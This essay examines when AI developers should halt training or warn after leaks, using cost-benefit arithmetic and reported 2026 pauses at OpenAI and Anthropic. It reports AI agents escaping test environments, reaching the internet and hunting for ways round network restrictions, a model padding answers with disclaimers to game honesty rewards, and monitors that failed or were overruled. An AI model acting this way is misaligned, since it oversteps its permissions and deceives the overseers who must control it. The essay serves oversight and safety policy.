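Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls Delangue's argument overstated. He says a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences. The two views are easier to reconcile if defenders receive a model before everyone else, as Z.ai's partners did. A short delay before public release then keeps most of the benefit of openness, if the partners include the maintainers of widely used software. The delay would do less for small organisations that are not partners.

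The case for openness is strongest when a model adds little to what attackers can already do, or when defenders can fix its dangers.

### Cutting off the computers

People who cannot recover a model may still be able to stop others from running it, because large models need powerful chips. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) examine what governments would need for such a halt. The three are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They distinguish between restrictions on training a model, training an existing model further, and using it. Once a dangerous model exists, they write, controls would have to focus on its use, and measures aimed at training would matter less.

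This limits a better-known proposal, the "Compute Pause Button". Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want to prevent very large training runs by restricting access to chips. They chose to intervene at training because it comes before a dangerous model exists. Their button could stop someone from training a larger successor to a leaked model, but people could keep using the leaked one.

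Barnett and colleagues rate how ready each measure is. They see no technological obstacle to monitoring or restricting the chips in data centres, or to limiting the release of open models. Securing weights against theft still needs significant work. Three measures that would matter most after a leak get the lowest rating: controls on personal computers, models that run only on particular hardware, and models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes. This rating means that a measure has no working prototype or that important parts of it are still undefined. The ratings cover only technology, so a highly rated measure could still fail for lack of a law or an international agreement.

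In an emergency, shutting down a model that runs only in data centres would be technically fairly simple. If it had spread across personal computers, finding every copy could be "very difficult or effectively impossible". The researchers suggest further research into shutting down parts of the electricity grid, disabling electronics over a wide area and using cyber weapons, but they do not know whether any shutdown on that scale is feasible. Such measures would also harm many people who had never used the model.

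A model's size may keep it off most personal computers for a while. Cornelißen puts the minimum for running GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop's memory. But in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of the best models within a year. Controls on data centres may therefore contain a leaked model for some time, but they probably can't contain the same abilities for much longer than a year. Governments would have to prepare those controls before the leak, and a developer's staff could not impose them.

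### Warning instead of stopping

Before anyone copies the weights, staff with a halt right can prevent the danger by delaying a publication or cutting a connection. After the weights have been copied, evidence that would have justified a halt should entitle staff to start a warning. They should still be able to halt updates and new versions that would make the copies more dangerous, and to close the route a thief used to get in.

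Switching off the developer's own copy after a theft may be a mistake. Staff can use it to find software flaws that the stolen model could exploit, and warn the companies responsible for the software before attackers find those flaws. A stop-work rule that automatically shut the model down after a leak would prevent this work and leave the thief's copy running. Staff would need to keep their copy isolated and use it only for defence.

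The warning has to reach people who can act on it. For a model that is good at hacking, these are mainly software makers, and staff should tell them privately so they can release fixes before anyone publishes the details. For a model that could help to make a pathogen, they include public health agencies and companies that make DNA. Websites and data centres need a way to recognise the copied weights, although someone who alters a copy may be able to disguise it.

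Management may hesitate to warn anyone that the weights have been copied, because doing so means admitting to a theft or a mistaken release. A halt right that ended once the weights were copied outside the company would be useless to staff by then. The developer should therefore decide before any release who may send a warning and who will receive it, and set a deadline after which staff may send it without management's approval.

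## Checking and lifting a halt when the danger cannot be seen

Somebody eventually has to end a halt, whereas a developer never has to take back a warning about copied weights. On a building site, deciding whether to end a halt usually takes less than an hour. A supervisor looks at the trench wall, then either calls the crew back or sends for timber to prop it up. "Stop first, ask later" works there because checking is quick, so a mistaken stop wastes little time. Finding out whether a model is dangerous can take weeks, and each day of checking adds to the delay caused by a false alarm.

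### What a mistaken stop costs

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm that a halt would avert, *c* the cost of each day of the halt and *d* the number of days needed to check. If the check is reliable, a halt pays when

*p* × *H* > *c* × *d*.

Suppose a stopped crew costs $24,000 a day and a collapse would do $10 million of harm. If the check takes an hour, the stop costs $1,000 and is worthwhile when the chance of a collapse exceeds 1 in 10,000. If the check takes 21 days, the stop costs $504,000 and is worthwhile only when the chance exceeds about 5 per cent. The site could therefore accept almost 10,000 false alarms for every real danger with the one-hour check, but only about 19 with the 21-day check.

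The harm from an AI model might be much greater, which would lower the required probability again. If halting a training run costs $1 million a day and the harm would be $1 billion, a 21-day halt breaks even at a probability of 2.1 per cent. But the developer is guessing at *H*, while the site supervisor has a fair idea of how much harm a collapse would do.

A developer can also shorten the check by monitoring its models in advance, so that when an alarm comes, investigators already have a record of what the model did. This can take a lot of computing. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the activity it monitored.

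### A short first hold

A developer can keep much of the building-site rule by dividing the halt into two stages. Any employee with a reasonable suspicion could order a one-day halt. To extend it, someone would have to explain in writing what they suspect, which check would settle the matter and how long that check would take.

In the earlier example, halting the run costs $1 million a day. If there is a 1 in 200 chance that the danger is real, the expected harm averted is $5 million, so a 21-day halt costing $21 million would not be worthwhile. But suppose a one-day check clears nine in ten false alarms and never clears a real danger. The first day costs $1 million, and about 10 per cent of alarms go on to the remaining 20 days, which adds $2.1 million on average. The total of $3.1 million is less than the expected harm averted, so starting the halt is worthwhile. With the check, the lowest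 probability of real danger that justifies starting a halt falls from 2.1 per cent to about 0.3 per cent.

The gain depends on how good the first look is. If it clears only half of the false alarms, the probability needed is 1.1 per cent. The first look may also clear real dangers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this happening with training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. Automated monitors correctly flagged flawed tasks, but Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use for longer than they should have.

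The developer also has to decide what happens if nobody responds to a hold. If the hold lapses, a manager can defeat it by doing nothing, but if it continues, one employee can freeze a run for weeks. The developer could require a written decision within the day to keep or lift the hold, and refer the matter to someone outside the project if nobody decides by then.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both described short holds, but neither has described one that an ordinary employee can order on suspicion. The closest example of stopping first and investigating later is a detector that Anthropic built for its tests last summer. When a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the detector blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm ends one task out of many thousands.

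OpenAI's 30-minute rule reverses this order, because the activity can continue while staff investigate an alert. Pausing the $1 million run for half an hour would cost about $21,000, which seems cheap when an agent may be attacking somebody. But ten such alerts a day would stop the run for about a fifth of the time, so OpenAI would need accurate alerts before it could afford to pause the run at every alert.

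Anthropic is also trying a hold that doesn't require anyone to suspect a danger. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve future models. The wait applies to every such model, so nobody has to accuse a colleague's project of being dangerous. It doesn't prevent other uses of the model.

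### OpenAI's halt after the Hugging Face attack

Sources disagree about when OpenAI first halted training in 2026. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the halt to July. *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026), published on 18 August, describes a pause that had not yet begun.

OpenAI's own account, published the same day, describes two stops. Immediately after the attack in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI described that pause in the past tense, so it must have begun by about 4 August. The halt started in July, and the public learned on 18 August how long part of it had lasted.

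That timing also fits OpenAI's later statement that the attack prompted the two-week pause, because the company did not reach its conclusion about Astra until 7 August.

OpenAI did not name the person who made the decision. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause, which was the first time the company had paused any development over safety.

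OpenAI lifted the first stop in stages. It restored a limited way to run code "fairly quickly", then examined each remaining workload separately. This resembles a short, broad hold followed by a decision on each extension. OpenAI published no restart condition in advance for the two-week pause. It later said it had used the pause to strengthen its research systems, try to break into them and extend its monitoring. It judged this enough to restart, but in September another agent reached the internet from a training run.

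### Anthropic's summer pause

Anthropic's own pause was mostly over by the time the company disclosed it on 31 August, though reports the next day made it look like a September event. The company had paused after three incidents that it disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests, and a fourth that Britain's AISI reported on 4 August.

Anthropic stopped outside organisations' hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for those models "for several weeks", while lower-risk training continued. Like OpenAI, it attributed the decision to the company rather than a particular person.

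Anthropic told Axios that the pause was meant to gain time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated test environments (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). By 31 August it had largely done so, deploying its detector in both tests and training and moving its high-risk internal hacking tests to stronger isolation. Outside testers had to let a model try to break out of its test environment, under close supervision, before the real test began. Some high-risk training environments still needed a manual review or a better detector.

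Anthropic announced the halt only after lifting most of it, so nobody outside the company could compare the restart with a condition set beforehand. The timing is also awkward for Anthropic, because part of the halt was probably under way in mid-August, when the company was saying that its most capable models did not require a pause.

### OpenAI's second halt

After the automatic shutdown failed on 20 September, staff stopped the affected run by hand. On 25 September OpenAI announced a much wider pause. Its incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), attributes the pause to the escape on 20 September. Some reports connected the pause to unexpected behavior by OpenAI's agents on US government websites, because the company had disclosed that behavior hours before the announcement.

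The pause covered all training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The company could still run those models without tools and continue training weaker ones. OpenAI again did not say who made the decision.

This time OpenAI published its restart condition in advance. It would first confirm that it had closed the gap the agent had used, then do more red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to break through its own defences. Condon reported a separate, vaguer statement in which OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again.

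Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the escape. The wider pause had lasted about six days from its announcement. OpenAI told the public about the restart on 23 October, about three weeks later, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

OpenAI says it met both parts of the condition. After the Hugging Face attack, it had cut many of the connections through which a model might reach the internet but kept some for measurement, record-keeping and identity checks. 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage, describes how OpenAI then had AI agents attack these services. The agents found that almost all of them had flaws that gave limited internet access. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its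 network restrictions and informed its suppliers.

These findings suggest that the checks during the summer halt were too weak. They also explain why OpenAI is keeping internet access blocked during frontier training until it judges its safeguards good enough, instead of returning to its old arrangements. This turned a full halt into a conditional one like the order at Hanford.

### Anthropic's delayed start

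Anthropic's fourth-quarter halt had a named decision-maker, Dario Amodei, who announced on 30 November that the company had put off pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident or specific concern had prompted it, and that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

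The delay is the least like a stop-work order because it interrupted nothing already running. It applied to the first stage of training for one model, and research with existing models could continue. Amodei still called it substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day.

Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. It has not said what progress would satisfy it, so outsiders may not be able to tell in January whether it has met the condition.

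### What prompts a developer to stop

Three of these four halts followed incidents, which supports the idea that developers react more readily to visible harm than to test results or forecasts. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a pseudonymous commentator, widely believed to work at OpenAI, who drew the same lesson and wrote, "Next time let's do it proactively".

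The pattern is weaker when other stops are counted. OpenAI paused work on Astra in August because of a test result. Anthropic also described two earlier interventions, both prompted by what it saw while monitoring training. In February, the model Mythos Preview began leaving notes for an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to earn rewards meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier copy.

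In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. New environments were arriving faster than staff could check them, and some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Staff flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems, and each one had to pass a new review before returning to training.

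| What prompted the stop | Stop in 2026 | Length | What ended it, or will end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | OpenAI, after the Hugging Face attack | Two weeks for some training | OpenAI's judgement after stronger security and monitoring |
| Incident | Anthropic, summer | Several weeks | New detector and isolation; some environments still waited on 31 August |
| Incident | OpenAI, September | 6 to 11 days | Repairs and red-teaming, with the internet still blocked |
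| Test result | OpenAI, Astra | Varied by workload | New security controls |
| Signs during training | Anthropic, February | Three days of training discarded | Restart from an earlier copy, with changed tasks |
| Signs during training | Anthropic, April | About a month | New review of each repaired environment |
| General caution | Anthropic, November | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |

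If incidents and other warnings were equally likely to lead to a halt, at least three of four halts would follow incidents about 31 per cent of the time by chance. Incidents account for fewer than half of all seven stops. The cases are also not independent, because they come from two rival companies in one year, and each knew what the other was doing.

A proper test would also have to include the occasions when nobody stopped. If developers halt after half of their incidents but only one in fifty worrying test results, an incident is more likely to lead to a halt, even if the two kinds of halt are equally common. Companies rarely publish the worrying results they decide to accept. They also have less reason to announce a stop that no outsider would notice. Anthropic described the February and April episodes in a post about the summer's incidents, and without those incidents it might never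 have mentioned them.

None of the four training halts came from ordinary staff using a right to stop work. An employee stopped the affected OpenAI run by hand on 20 September, but the company then decided on the wider pause. More than 1,100 employees of AI developers signed a letter that summer asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI if needed, and Nolan reports that some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses. However, Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed it, so staff were hardly overruling management.

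### The proof that returned the 737 MAX to service

Aviation regulators faced a clearer version of the restart problem with the Boeing 737 MAX. In October 2018, a MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. A system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

That December, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. It had told pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. The FAA grounded the fleet only after a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people.

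The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. The FAA ended it in November 2020 by listing what each aircraft needed before it could carry passengers again. The new software compared two sensors and kept MCAS off if they disagreed. It also limited how often and how strongly MCAS could act, so pilots could always overcome it. Airlines had to install the software, reroute some wiring, test the sensors and test-fly each aircraft. Pilots had to train for the fault in a simulator.

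An inspector could determine whether an aircraft had met these conditions, but meeting them showed only that Boeing had fixed a known fault. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because bolts were missing, a fault unrelated to MCAS.

### When the fault is a tendency

Some AI faults, like the one in the MAX, can be located and fixed. Engineers could close the gap in OpenAI's network restrictions that the agent used in September, and test whether it stayed closed. But the agent had also looked for a way around those restrictions, and nobody could point to the part of the model responsible. IANS reports that the training already correctly penalised this behaviour, yet the agent still did it. According to TechSpot, OpenAI decided not to resume training that model and planned a new run with more work on alignment.

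One possible proof is a long series of clean tests. If a model never misbehaves in *n* independent trials, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate of misbehaviour is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 clean trials. At just under that rate, a model that carried out a million tasks a day could still misbehave almost 100 times daily. The calculation also assumes that the model acts the same way in tests as in use, but models can sometimes recognise a test.

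A developer can also look for what causes the tendency. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

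This experiment is the closest anyone has come to testing a suspected cause of such behaviour by deliberately reintroducing it. It gives Anthropic good reason to require that environments pass a review before they return to training. But it shows only that cheating in training can cause the behaviour, and Anthropic says there are other causes.

Another option is to test whatever contains the tendency, without proving the tendency itself. The cartridge tests at Hanford established that a filter worked without identifying what had made people ill. OpenAI took a similar approach when it banned internet access during training. It justified the ban by the current state of alignment research, monitoring and network security, in effect conceding that it cannot yet show that its models will stay within bounds without a barrier. A barrier is easier to test than a model's character, but it still needs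 thorough testing, as the flaws in almost all of OpenAI's remaining connections show.

A restart after a fault of this kind might therefore need evidence about both the model and the barrier. Before restarting, the developer could publish how many trials it will run, the maximum number of failures it will accept and who will attack the barrier. Anthropic did something similar in the spring, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work and set strict criteria for each team to meet before returning to its old job. It has so far published nothing as specific for its November delay.

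None of the 40 AI governance instruments that Perez examined fully explains when a stopped system may resume. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad-hoc decisions to slow down". All four halts fell short of this because the company that wanted to restart also decided whether it was ready.

### When a halt works and nothing happens

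An AI developer may never get confirmation that a halt was right. On a construction site, a trench wall sometimes falls an hour after the crew has climbed out, and everyone can see that the person who stopped the work was right. But if a halt prevents a model from helping someone make a pathogen next year, the year will pass without an attack, as it probably would have without the halt. Meanwhile, everyone can immediately see the idle chips, the missed launch date and the rival's new product.

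If the FAA had grounded the MAX in December 2018 because of its own estimate, the 157 people on the Ethiopian flight would have lived, but nobody would have known that the grounding had saved them. Airlines would have lost months of business, and the agency could have justified the grounding only with its estimate.

This missing feedback can gradually turn a company against halts. Managers will remember several expensive halts that seemed pointless and none that demonstrably prevented a disaster. Employees who called them may gain a reputation for panicking. Even Anthropic can say only that it "suspects" its checks on training environments may have prevented worse incidents. Its experiment with the 80 flawed environments is partly an attempt to find out, by simulating the model it might have built without those checks.

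One reply is to judge a halt on the evidence available at the time. The judges in the TNS case did roughly this, without asking whether any of the uranium workers later developed cancer. A developer could do the same if whoever called the halt recorded the suspicion, the evidence, a rough probability and the planned check before anyone knew the outcome.

The check itself can also show whether stopping to look was justified, long before any harm would occur. A supervisor who finds a crack in the trench wall knows the stop was justified, even if the wall never falls. OpenAI's red-teaming found flaws in almost every connection it had kept, and Anthropic found problems in more than a tenth of its environments, so both companies learned that they had been right to check.

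When a 1 in 200 chance of danger justifies a halt, about 199 of every 200 such halts will be false alarms, so a company that punished people for false alarms would soon receive no alarms at all. It would do better to judge halts in groups. If staff put the chance of a real fault at 5 per cent in each of 40 halts, they should find a fault in about two. Finding none is weak evidence that they are too cautious, since this would happen about 13 per cent of the time even if their estimates were right. If they find faults in ten, they are probably waiting too long to call a halt.

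A company with two major halts a year will never collect enough cases for this. Short holds would be far more common, so the company could also learn from them sooner whether staff were raising the alarm too often or too late.

Managers who refuse a halt should also have to record their reasons. Otherwise a company would have a record of every halt that proved unnecessary but not of the warnings it dismissed.
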